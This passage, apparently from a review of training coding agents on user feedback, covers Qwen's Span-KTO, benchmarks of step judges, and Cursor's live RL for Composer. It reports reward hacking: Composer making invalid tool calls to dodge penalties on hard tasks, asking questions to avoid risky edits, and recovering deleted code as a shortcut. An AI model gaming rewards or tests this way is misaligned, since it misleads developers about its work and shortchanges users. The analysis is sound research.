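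*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler skill. A judge sees the history of a tool-using run and two possible next actions, and has to pick the correct one. The benchmark has 984 such pairs, and guessing would score 50 percent. Some pairs combine an action from a known solution with a different action that a model chose at the same point. For others, a model found the first mistake in a failed run and wrote a correction. Three models then voted on whether the supposedly correct action was better, and people checked some of the split votes. Human judgments matched the labels for 96 percent of a sample of 100 pairs.

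| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained as a judge with GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

The small trained judge has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and its training data included other pairs from that source. Claude 4.5 Haiku did better on GTA and ToolTalk, which the small judge had not trained on. Although GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were two of the three models that voted on the labels, as judges they preferred the action labeled wrong in more than half of the BFCL pairs. Either many of these pairs came from split votes, or the models' verdicts depend on how the question is asked. Both would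 make the BFCL labels less trustworthy than the 96 percent figure suggests.

A judge's accuracy on the benchmark seems to matter in practice. When Li and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at a task, the more accurate judges improved results more, and several with accuracy below 50 percent made results worse.

### Which labels reached training

None of these studies trained an agent on human labels of its steps. Wang and colleagues used their labels to evaluate agents and judges, and left process rewards to future work. MisActBench is also for evaluation only. CUAVerifierBench tests verifiers, but its 140 in-house runs also guided the design of the Universal Verifier, so that verifier's results on those runs may be slightly inflated. Pisupati and colleagues offer Counsel as training data for judges but have tried it only as examples in a prompt. They gave twenty correct criticisms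 to a judge that could prompt a customer-service agent to retry, and this produced a small but significant improvement. ToolPRMBench did train judges, but mostly on labels from models.

Hu and colleagues trained an agent, but used their human labels only for testing. For the training set, they built tasks in which the correct value at every stage is known, so a program could find the root cause of a failure by comparing the agent's values with the correct ones. A model then continued from the faulty state, with hints about the mistake, until it completed the task. The researchers deleted the hints before training. After fine-tuning on 8,577 of these recoveries, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model recovered from 10.3 percent of its own earlier failures, up from 0.35 percent. Its success rate on new tasks from scratch rose from 9.2 to 24.5 percent. The same amount of training on clean demonstrations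 raised that rate only to 13.8 percent and did not improve recovery. This is more direct evidence for learning from flawed runs than *OPENCUA* provided. The trained model still never recovered from mistakes 20 or more steps old, which is when the screenshot of the mistake begins to drop out of its memory.

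## Feedback found in developers' replies: Qwen's coding assistant

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turned developers' replies to a coding assistant into training data. The developers were senior software engineers at the company who used the assistant for their daily work. Labelling every step of a run takes people hours, but a developer gives a judgment in seconds by typing "still doesn't work" or moving on to the next task.

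*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach earlier with chat. It used GPT-4 to look for user satisfaction and dissatisfaction in 148,715 ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-4 found at least one of them in about 13 percent. When a user complained, the answer that caused the complaint became the rejected one, and GPT-4 wrote a preferred answer guided by a summary of what the user wanted. This produced 20,281 pairs. A better version of a coding session is harder to produce than a better chat answer, and the Qwen Team used a training method that does not need pairs.

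### The verdict and its fairness

An LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, goes through each conversation round by round. It reads every user message after the first as a verdict on the previous round, which is positive, negative or neutral. It has to cite the user's words as evidence and choose neutral when the message is ambiguous. In a separate field, it records whether the verdict was fair. These cases come from the judge's instructions:

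| What the user does | Situation | Verdict | Fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it works this time and asks for an addition | The assistant has just fixed a fault | Positive | Yes |
| Says "okay" and names the next test | The assistant has finished the previous test | Neutral | Yes |
| Asks for a different login method | The user had not specified one before | Neutral | Yes |
| Pastes an error message | The error came from running the assistant's code | Negative | Yes |
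| Complains that the assistant cannot even read a file | Another program has locked the file | Negative | No |
| Says the code looks fine | The code contains a function that never stops calling itself | Positive | No |

Using two fields keeps the judge's opinion of the code separate from the user's, so a developer can discard unfair complaints and undeserved approvals. Under the instructions, undeserved approvals must not serve as positive examples. The judge considered 98.9 percent of the users' evaluations reasonable. The Qwen Team writes that training can filter out the unfair ones or give them less weight, but doesn't say whether it did either.

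In the shop example, the customer in run B might complain about the missing refund, and the judge could mark the complaint as unfair because the payment tool had timed out. The customer in run A would probably say thank you. To mark that approval as undeserved, the judge would need the shop's rule requiring an identity check. A developer would usually put such a rule in the system prompt, but the pipeline removes system prompts and most tool output before passing a conversation to the judge.

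Even a judge with the full record can miss faults. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult prompts and had models revise them with and without simulated user feedback. They selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback fixed the error. As the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected version in 80.9 percent of these cases when Qwen3-8B had written both revisions, but in only 54.6 percent when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. So errors that a strong model overlooks without feedback also seem hard for a judge to see. Qwen's judge rejected very few complaints as unfair, so the more likely harm to its data is that the judge accepts a user's approval of faulty code.

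Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human labels and found a kappa of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The Qwen Team reports no such comparison.

### How often users object

The dataset has 125,528 trajectories and 535,737 round labels. Excluding the opening rounds, which only describe the task, 76.6 percent of the labels are neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive. When the assistant does well, users usually make their next request without praising it. Of the negative labels, 56.6 percent concern errors in carrying out the task and 21.1 percent concern misunderstandings. The rest concern omissions, unrequested changes, inefficiency and poor communication.

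The judge was highly confident in 81.8 percent of the negative labels. Together with the other shares, this implies about 67,000 confident negative labels, but an appendix lists 79,105 that are both confident and fair. The paper does not explain the difference.

The Qwen Team also compares the round labels with the judge's verdict on each whole conversation. On average, 60.8 percent of rounds were labeled negative in failed conversations and 7.6 percent in successful ones. This is only weak confirmation of the round labels, because the same judge produces both labels in a single response. The final round of each conversation has no user reply, so about 23 percent of the assistant's rounds have no user feedback.

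Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, found much more criticism among open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions with coding agents. Their dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users pushed back in about 46 percent of their messages by correcting the agent's approach, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. The figure was 50.2 percent when interruptions were included.

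Part of the gap between 46 and 20 percent comes from definitions. *SWE-chat* counts a change of direction in the middle of a task as pushback, while Qwen's rules treat a change of mind without dissatisfaction as neutral. *SWE-chat* also has its classifier favour pushback when an unclear message contains words such as "wrong" or "you missed". The classifier matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. The users and agents differ too, so neither figure is a general rate of dissatisfaction. A developer's labelling rules can strongly affect how many rounds count as rejected.

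### Span-KTO

The Qwen Team compared three ways of training on these conversations. Plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate everything the assistant wrote, regardless of the labels. Reweighted SFT multiplies the loss on each token by 1.2 in approved rounds, 1.0 in neutral rounds and 0.8 in rejected ones. It still makes rejected behaviour more likely, though more slowly than plain SFT does.

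Span-KTO can make rejected behaviour less likely. It adapts Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases this method on a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. The method needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each output. In experiments with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat DPO, and it could match DPO with up to 90 percent fewer good examples. This suits Qwen's data, in which negative labels outnumber positive ones almost six to one.

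A span is a stretch of the assistant's output with a single verdict, normally its whole response to one user message. The reward of span $S_k$ is

$$r_\theta(x,S_k) = \sum_{t=s_k}^{e_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y_t$ is token $t$, and $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the positions of the span's first and last tokens. As in DPO, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward is positive if training has made the span more likely. The reference point $z$ is a running average of these rewards:

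$$z \leftarrow \alpha z + (1-\alpha)\,\bar r_{\text{batch}}$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{batch}}$ is the average reward of the labelled spans in the current batch, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly $z$ changes. The loss for a span is

$$\ell(S_k) = \begin{cases} -\lambda_w\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,S_k) - z)\big) & \text{if the user approved} \\ -\lambda_l\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r_\theta(x,S_k) - z)\big) & \text{if the user objected} \end{cases}$$

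where $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ are weights and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the reward. The usual KTO loss, as *MR-Align* (2025) gives it, also adds a constant, which makes no difference to training. On neutral rounds, Span-KTO uses the ordinary SFT loss, so the policy still imitates about three quarters of the rounds that received a reply.

The best setting was $\beta = 0.01$ and $\lambda_l = 1$. Suppose that $\lambda_w$ is also 1 and that $z$ stays at 10:

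| Span | Reward | $\beta(r-z)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, now | 30 | 0.2 | −0.550 |
| Approved, after becoming more likely | 60 | 0.5 | −0.622 |
| Rejected, now | 80 | 0.7 | −0.332 |
| Rejected, after becoming less likely | −40 | −0.5 | −0.622 |

Training lowers the loss by raising the approved span's reward and lowering the rejected span's. The two spans can come from unrelated conversations.

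The reward is a sum over tokens, whereas SWEET-RL worked only when it divided by message length. A rejected round of 10,000 tokens, each 5 percent more likely than under the starting model, has a reward of about 488. The logistic function is almost flat there, so training discourages this round with only about a thirtieth of the maximum strength. Long rounds may therefore have little influence once their probability has moved far from the starting model's.

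### Results on tests and on behaviour

The Qwen Team evaluated the best checkpoint from each method. The scores are percentages.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Average of SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual | OctoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.2 | 41.8 | 62.3 |
| Reweighted SFT | 55.2 | 44.4 | 67.0 |
| Span-KTO | 59.8 | 47.8 | 67.4 |

On Aone-bench, an internal software benchmark, Span-KTO scored 28.1 percent and SFT scored 14.8 percent. The gain over SFT on SWE-bench Verified is 5.6 points, although it appears as 5.9 in one passage of the paper. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in, reweighting alone produced nearly all of the gain.

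These results are more encouraging than earlier ones from chat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reported that training on users' feedback improved scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench but not on a harder one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback has seemed unhelpful partly because LLM judges overlook the improvements it produces. The SWE-bench evaluations avoid this problem because they use tests to check whether the code works.

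However, Span-KTO's lead depends on how long it was trained. The 47.8 average comes from the best checkpoint within two passes through the data. With the same settings, the best checkpoint within one pass averaged 42.2, barely above SFT, and scored 53.3 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly below SFT. The paper does not report how many passes the SFT model had. It also omits scores for the model before training, so part of Span-KTO's lead could come from avoiding damage that SFT did.

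Discarding the rejected rounds made the model worse. The average on the three SWE-bench tests was 37.2 percent with their weight set to zero and 35.1 percent with a weight of 0.5. Of the reduced weights tested, only 0.8 beat plain SFT. Removing every conversation that ended in failure or abandonment did not help much either. The Qwen Team concludes that rejected rounds still contain text worth imitating. But Span-KTO never imitates them and scored highest, so they may be more useful for showing the policy what to avoid. The average rose surprisingly sharply between weights of 0.5 and 0.8, from 35.1 to 44.4 percent. Chance may account for some of this increase, because the team repeated its evaluations but reports no repeated training runs.

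An LLM judge also scored the agents' behaviour on SWE-bench Verified from 0 to 4 in the six categories used for complaints. Its instructions were to assess conduct, such as whether the agent reported its checks honestly or kept retrying a failed command, and not to lower a score just because the agent failed the task. On solved tasks, Span-KTO's scores were 0.5 to 6.8 percent higher than SFT's. On unsolved tasks, its scores were higher by 34.5 percent for efficiency, 26.5 percent for communication and 13.9 percent for execution.

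An agent that stops sooner and explains what went wrong is useful even when it fails, and a pass-or-fail test would not reward this. But no users took part in this evaluation, so the scores are a model's estimate of what would annoy them. The two agents also failed on different sets of tasks, which makes the comparison less exact.

### What a reply leaves out

A round can contain dozens of turns, and Span-KTO gives them all the same label, so one bad edit also penalizes the sensible work before it, as with GRPO's run-level advantages. A user may also be objecting to work from several rounds earlier rather than the latest round.

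Interruptions are more precise, since they show at which turn the user lost patience. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted 4.5 percent of rounds. In 14.7 percent of interrupted rounds, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends its planning phase. This call makes up only about 0.1 percent of all tool calls, so users stopped the agent unusually often just before it began to carry out a plan. A developer could use such an interruption to label the plan without labeling the research that preceded it.

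The Qwen Team found 9,253 cases in which the assistant corrected its work after a complaint and the user accepted the correction. A preference pair made from the two attempts would not meet the same-state condition for judging a turn, because the second attempt starts with changed files and the user's explanation. The second attempt may be better because the assistant knew more.

Users can only object to problems they notice. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each commit (a saved set of changes to a project). Commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when agents had written more than 99 percent of the committed code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. The developers had accepted this code, so a method that learns from acceptance could reinforce the same faults. Senior engineers may notice more than most users, which would make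 Qwen's labels better but less typical of what another company would collect.

Qwen-Plus labelled data for another Qwen model, so both may miss the same problems. The paper shows that training with the labels works better than imitating the same conversations. However, it includes no experiment that trains the same model with reinforcement learning on test results, so it doesn't show whether the labels add anything to a test-based reward. Unlike Cursor's Composer, which trains continuously on signals from its product, this method learns from old logs, and the assistant that produced them may make different mistakes from the model being trained.

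### Learning from what users keep

Many users correct an agent's work without writing a complaint. According to Baumann and colleagues, only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote ended up in a commit, and users deleted most of the rest themselves. The final code is therefore another source of feedback on what the user wanted.

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model at Tencent on the code users ended up with after a suggestion. When the model suggests code at the cursor, the system records the text before and after the cursor. It waits until the user moves to another file or edits the surrounding text, then takes whatever code is now between the two recorded parts. An LLM shortens this code to what a single suggestion should have contained, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe samples. SFT on 50,000 samples teaches the model to produce the user's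 version straight away. Some samples are empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing.

Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. Among outside users, the acceptance rate was 25.0 percent for the earlier model and 37.6 percent for the one trained with Echo. The model's share of all code rose much less, from 35.2 to 38.3 percent inside Tencent. Part of the higher acceptance rate may therefore come from the model making fewer unwanted suggestions, which is also useful.

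A completion is a single output, so the user's final code is what the model should have written. For an agent, the final files don't show which searches, edits and tests would have produced them. Dong and colleagues leave the extension to agents for future work, and warn that the code a user keeps may be a quick fix rather than a good solution.

### More attempts from one piece of feedback

A user judges only the attempt the agent made, but GRPO needs several attempts at the same task. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (November 2026), Tan, Li and colleagues generate the missing attempts afterwards. Their system saves the workspace before each task. After the user gives feedback, it restores seven copies of the workspace and has the agent retry the task in each, without showing it the feedback. A frozen copy of the starting model turns the original attempt and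 the feedback into a rubric, scores the seven new attempts against it, and passes the scores to a GRPO-style update.

The original attempt stays out of this group because the frozen model gives higher scores than the user does. Suppose the user gives the original 0.6, and the model gives seven equally good attempts 0.8. If all eight were in one group, training would penalise the original because the user scored it more strictly. Among the seven, the model's upward bias raises every score equally and cancels out.

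Tan and colleagues trained a small Gemma 4 model on 1,800 research tasks and, separately, on 2,000 office tasks. They compared their method with REINFORCE++, which learns only from the original attempts. The table shows average scores out of 100 on new tasks.

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| Seven further attempts | 41.2 | 46.8 |

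Most of the gain on research tasks came from learning on the original attempts, and the further attempts added about four points. Giving REINFORCE++ twice as many updates, to match the training compute, did not close the gap. In a shorter experiment where 80 percent of the feedback was misleading, the method still beat both the untrained model and a version that ignored the feedback. The rubric draws on the task and the original attempt as well as the feedback, which limits the harm from bad feedback.

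This study simulated its users with an LLM that had a hidden rubric. The LLM gave every result a numerical score and a written comment, which is far more informative than most replies in Qwen's logs. The closest test of sparsity removed half of this feedback, but more than three quarters of the Qwen engineers' replies contained no verdict.

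## Training on live product use: Cursor's Composer

The Qwen Team trained on logs that an earlier assistant had produced. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, collects reactions to the model it is currently training. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor releases a version of its Composer model, turns users' reactions into rewards, and releases an updated version about five hours later. They also described two ways in which the policy exploited those rewards. (The editor became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

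### Cursor Tab, the predecessor

Cursor first used this method for Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or rejects it by carrying on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

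$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of possible follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The trained model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both changes are relative and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). In that case, they benefited mainly from seeing fewer unwanted suggestions.

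Tab's training rests on the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in RL:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the average reward, $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the model's action, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. Each action becomes more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The average covers actions sampled from the current policy $\pi_\theta$. Old samples no longer fit the formula after an update, so Cursor needed new reactions for every step. With more than 400 million requests a day, it could release a Tab checkpoint and collect the next batch of data in 1.5 to 2 hours.

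### The five-hour loop

Composer does more than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many turns. The editor records how users respond to Composer's work. Cursor converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users and repeats the cycle.

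One of the tests is CursorBench, which uses tasks from the sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench, and has a much shorter description.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but Jackson and colleagues argue that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer. Learning from real users avoids the errors an LLM makes when it simulates the user. These errors affected several of the earlier methods.

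Fresh data matters for Composer for the same reason it does for Tab. Suppose the current policy asks a clarifying question in 5 percent of its replies, nearly always when a request is ambiguous, and users respond well. An update then makes it ask more often. If Cursor kept training on the old logs, it would keep encouraging questions even after the policy had begun to ask them about clear requests, because those logs contain no complaints about unnecessary questions. New logs from the updated policy would contain such complaints. Old logs can still be useful for other kinds of training. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained a later model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*.

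In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks points out that a real request yields only one rollout, while a simulated task can yield 16 or 128. GRPO cannot learn from a single rollout, so Cursor must use a different, unpublished method for live training. Cursor also needs large batches to detect progress despite the noise. The model must already be good when live training begins, because people stop using a bad agent and then provide no feedback. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in the same interview that Cursor first teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation.

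Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit remains in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Latency is a length of time, so its percentage change must be relative. For the other two measures, Cursor does not say whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points, and it gives no starting rates. If 20 percent of users' follow-ups had been dissatisfied, a relative fall of 3.13 percent would leave 19.4 percent, and a fall of 3.13 points would leave 16.9 percent. All three figures are in the same format, which suggests that they are all relative. If so, the first two changes are small. Cursor also omits the number of users, the length of the test and any margin of error. The table does not show whether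 the new version did the same work faster or answered sooner because it did less.

### Two gaps in the reward

The first failure came from a data-cleaning rule. Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request, so the policy learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail.

Suppose, for example, that a satisfied user counts as a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied one as −1, and that Composer satisfies the user on 20 percent of attempts at some hard task. An ordinary attempt then gets an average reward of −0.6. Discarding a run that contains an invalid call has the same effect on the update as giving it a reward of zero, which is better than −0.6. Training therefore makes ordinary attempts less likely, and because the probabilities must add up to one, invalid calls become more likely even though no reward directly encouraged them.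 On an easy task with a 90 percent success rate, an ordinary attempt gets an average of +0.8, so an invalid call is the worse choice.

Cursor corrected this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. In the hard task, an invalid call now scores −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for an attempt. OpenSearch-VL never penalises a run that ends in three tool errors, so its policy could similarly avoid a penalty by causing those errors.

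The second failure came from the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. A bad edit could lower the reward but writing no code could not, so Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell steeply. Some questions are useful, so the reward should favour asking when a request is ambiguous and editing when it is clear. Jackson and colleagues write that "the incentive never reverses" because of a quirk in the reward.

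They do not describe the quirk, but a simple reward with this property gives 0 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. An edit that succeeds with probability $p$ has an average reward of $-(1-p)$, so asking a question scores higher unless the edit is certain to succeed. Tab's reward avoided this because an accepted suggestion received a higher reward than showing nothing. Raising the reward for a good edit to +1 would change the average to $2p-1$, and editing would score higher than asking whenever $p$ exceeds one half.

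Cursor noticed the falling editing rate through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised, though it has not published the new formula. The rate could be stable even if Composer asked too many questions about clear requests and too few about ambiguous ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists separate tests for this, one with ambiguous prompts and another with questions that the agent should answer without editing any code.

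Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to hide, because real users notice when an agent fails them. But users' reactions can expose the problem only if they reach the people or programs that check the reward. In the first failure, the pipeline threw away the runs that would have revealed the problem. Frequent releases can also spread a slow decline over many checkpoints, each of which looks acceptable. If Cursor released a checkpoint every five hours and each cut the editing rate by 1 percent, the rate would fall by more than a quarter in a week. Comparing each checkpoint with a much older one, as well as with the previous one, would make such a decline easier to see.

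### A hint for one turn: Composer 2.5

Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulation and applied one final reward to every token in a run, including the summaries the model writes when its context fills up. That reward included penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. But when a run contains hundreds of tool calls, a penalty hardly changes the total and does not show which call was at fault.

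Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an addition to training that works on single turns. In its example, the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and goes on to make valid calls. Afterwards, the training system returns to the faulty turn and inserts a short hint into the context about which tools are available. With the hint, the same model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. This version serves as the teacher. The student is the model with the original context, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's on that turn only. The ordinary reward for the whole run still applies.

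If $h$ is the context before the turn, $c$ is the hint and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens that the policy wrote, one form of the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{L} \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid h, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid h, c, y_{<k})}$$

where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree and grows as they differ. Training holds the teacher's probabilities fixed. Cursor confirms that it uses a KL loss, but not which way round it compares the two. The version above follows Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, who apply it to a whole answer. They show that the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's acts as an advantage for each possible token.

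Suppose that each tool's name is a single token and that the hint has this effect:

| Next tool | Without the hint | With the hint | Advantage from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing tool | 70% | 5% | −2.64 |
| A valid replacement | 20% | 85% | +1.45 |
| Any other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

If the run ended well and had a run-level advantage of +0.5, the call to the missing tool would get +0.5 like everything else in the run, so training would make the mistake more likely. The hint counteracts this and shows which tool the agent should have called. The system doesn't need to rerun the task, because it only recomputes the probabilities of tokens in the existing turn. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) instead has the policy write a second answer after a critique, then trains it to do as well on the first attempt.

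A list of available tools is a safe hint because the agent normally has that information already. A hint that revealed a fact the agent could not have found out would teach it to guess. Letting SWEET-RL's critic read the solution carried the same risk. Cursor also used hints for coding style and communication, where the right correction is more a matter of opinion. It has not explained who or what selects the turns and writes the hints, so it is unclear how often the hints are wrong.

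### Evidence for the hints

Cursor presents Composer 2.5 as a substantial improvement on Composer 2, but reports no comparison of training with and without the hints. Both models start from the same open checkpoint, Kimi K2.5, so the base model does not explain the difference. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, so the hints, the extra tasks or both could account for the improvement. The model solved some of these tasks by recovering deleted code from leftover files, a kind of shortcut that Qwen's monitor was built to catch.

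Hübotter and colleagues tested the related method in controlled experiments. After each attempt, their model is given an error message or failed test and acts as its own teacher. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent with this method and 41.2 percent with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts.

The results on tool calls, which are closer to Cursor's example, were mixed. These tasks gave no written feedback, so a successful attempt served as the hint for failed ones. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored 68.5 percent with hints and 67.7 percent with GRPO, while Olmo3-7B scored 62.1 percent with hints and 65.0 percent with GRPO. In both experiments the feedback applied to one whole answer, so neither tests whether a hint can correct one turn among hundreds.

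*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for agents. Conditioning the teacher on the environment's feedback produced "only modest policy improvements" by itself, and the paper proposes also training the model to predict that feedback. Cursor's hints state the desired correction, while raw feedback may leave the model to work it out. This plausibly makes the hints more effective, but Cursor's published results cannot confirm it.

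### What kept edits and follow-ups miss

A user may keep an edit without noticing its faults, as with the security flaws in the commits that Baumann and colleagues scanned. A user may also delete a useful edit because the plan changed or the edit was only an experiment. Since the measure counts only edits that Composer made, the policy can raise it by attempting just the easy part of a request.

Dissatisfied follow-ups are a check on some of this, because a user who gets half of what they asked for may complain. But a user who gives up and writes the code by hand sends no follow-up. A deleted edit also comes without a reason, unlike the written replies in Qwen's logs, which an LLM judge could mark as unfair.

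Both signals are also better at detecting problems that appear quickly. Jackson and colleagues report that users usually respond within an hour of an edit, which fits a five-hour release cycle. A fault discovered two weeks later would come from a checkpoint about 67 releases old. Cursor could use the fault to write a new test or simulated task, but training on it directly would bring back the problem of old data.

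Users give feedback less often when tasks take longer. A user who makes requests back to back can respond 30 times in five hours if each request takes ten minutes, but only twice if each takes two and a half hours, and each response then covers 15 times as much work. Jackson and colleagues expect this rarer feedback to be "crisper" because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. That should make it a more reliable measure of the whole run, but less useful for finding which turn was responsible for the result.

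When an agent works for longer than five hours, its user responds after a newer checkpoint has replaced it. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says Cursor has been shortening the training cycle to make training more stable, but will eventually need to lengthen it for longer tasks. Mistakes in the reward would then affect the product for longer before the next update could correct them. Hints could help locate the faulty turns in a long run that a user rejects, but Cursor has not reported using them in its live training.
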